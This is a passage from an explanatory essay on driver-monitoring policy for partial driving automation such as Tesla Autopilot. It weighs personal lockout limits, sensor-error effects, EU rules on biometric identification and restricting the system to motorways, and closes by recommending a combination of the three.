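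Past misuse should identify risky drivers much better than the personality questionnaires, which would flag mostly people who behave well. If the Teslas had imposed stricter limits for the rest of the month on anyone with two lockouts, this would have affected only 2 of the 14 drivers but could have prevented up to 10 of the 16 lockouts, because 10 happened after the driver's second. This calculation depends almost entirely on one person and tests the rule on the same data that suggested it, but it shows why a personal limit would be efficient when a small group of drivers offends persistently.

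A personal limit can also magnify sensor errors. Suppose a car wrongly records serious inattention on 2% of trips for most drivers, but on 10% of trips for drivers whose glasses interfere with the camera. If the car withdraws the system after two such records in 20 trips, it will wrongly penalise about 6% of careful drivers in the first group and 61% in the second. The penalty rate differs tenfold, although the error rate differs only fivefold. Drivers would need a way to see their record and challenge it.

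A record that lasts beyond one trip also requires the car to know who is driving. The European Commission forbids the distraction warning system from identifying people by their faces or other biometric data, but allows carmakers to adapt warnings to earlier events and the driver's behaviour. A car can do this within a trip without identifying the driver. To keep a longer record, a carmaker could use a personal key or profile, but people who share a car may also share a key. A careful parent might then be locked out of driver assistance because of a teenager's driving, or the teenager might benefit from the parent's good record.

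Carmakers should be cautious about letting drivers who rarely trigger alerts look away for longer, because months without trouble make these drivers complacent. It is safer to start with a limit that protects everyone and only tighten it from there.

Restricting where the system works is fair to drivers in a different way, because it relies on the car's location and not on a camera reading their faces. The restriction would prevent drivers from using Autopilot outside its intended range, as nearly half of the interviewed Tesla owners described doing. People on country roads would lose a feature that motorway drivers keep, and some would resent it.

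Restricting partial automation to motorways and similar roads doesn't make drivers more attentive. Reagan and colleagues analysed only driving on those roads, where the system is meant to work best, and group C was still distracted for a third of the time. With the restriction, an inattentive driver will meet fewer junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, but may still come upon a stopped lorry.

The three measures therefore work better together. A sensible combination would limit the system to suitable roads, apply a gaze limit that protects all drivers, and escalate faster for anyone who keeps looking away on the same trip. Repeated lockouts could then lead to a longer suspension, whereas the driver with 12 lockouts got Autopilot back at the start of every new trip.
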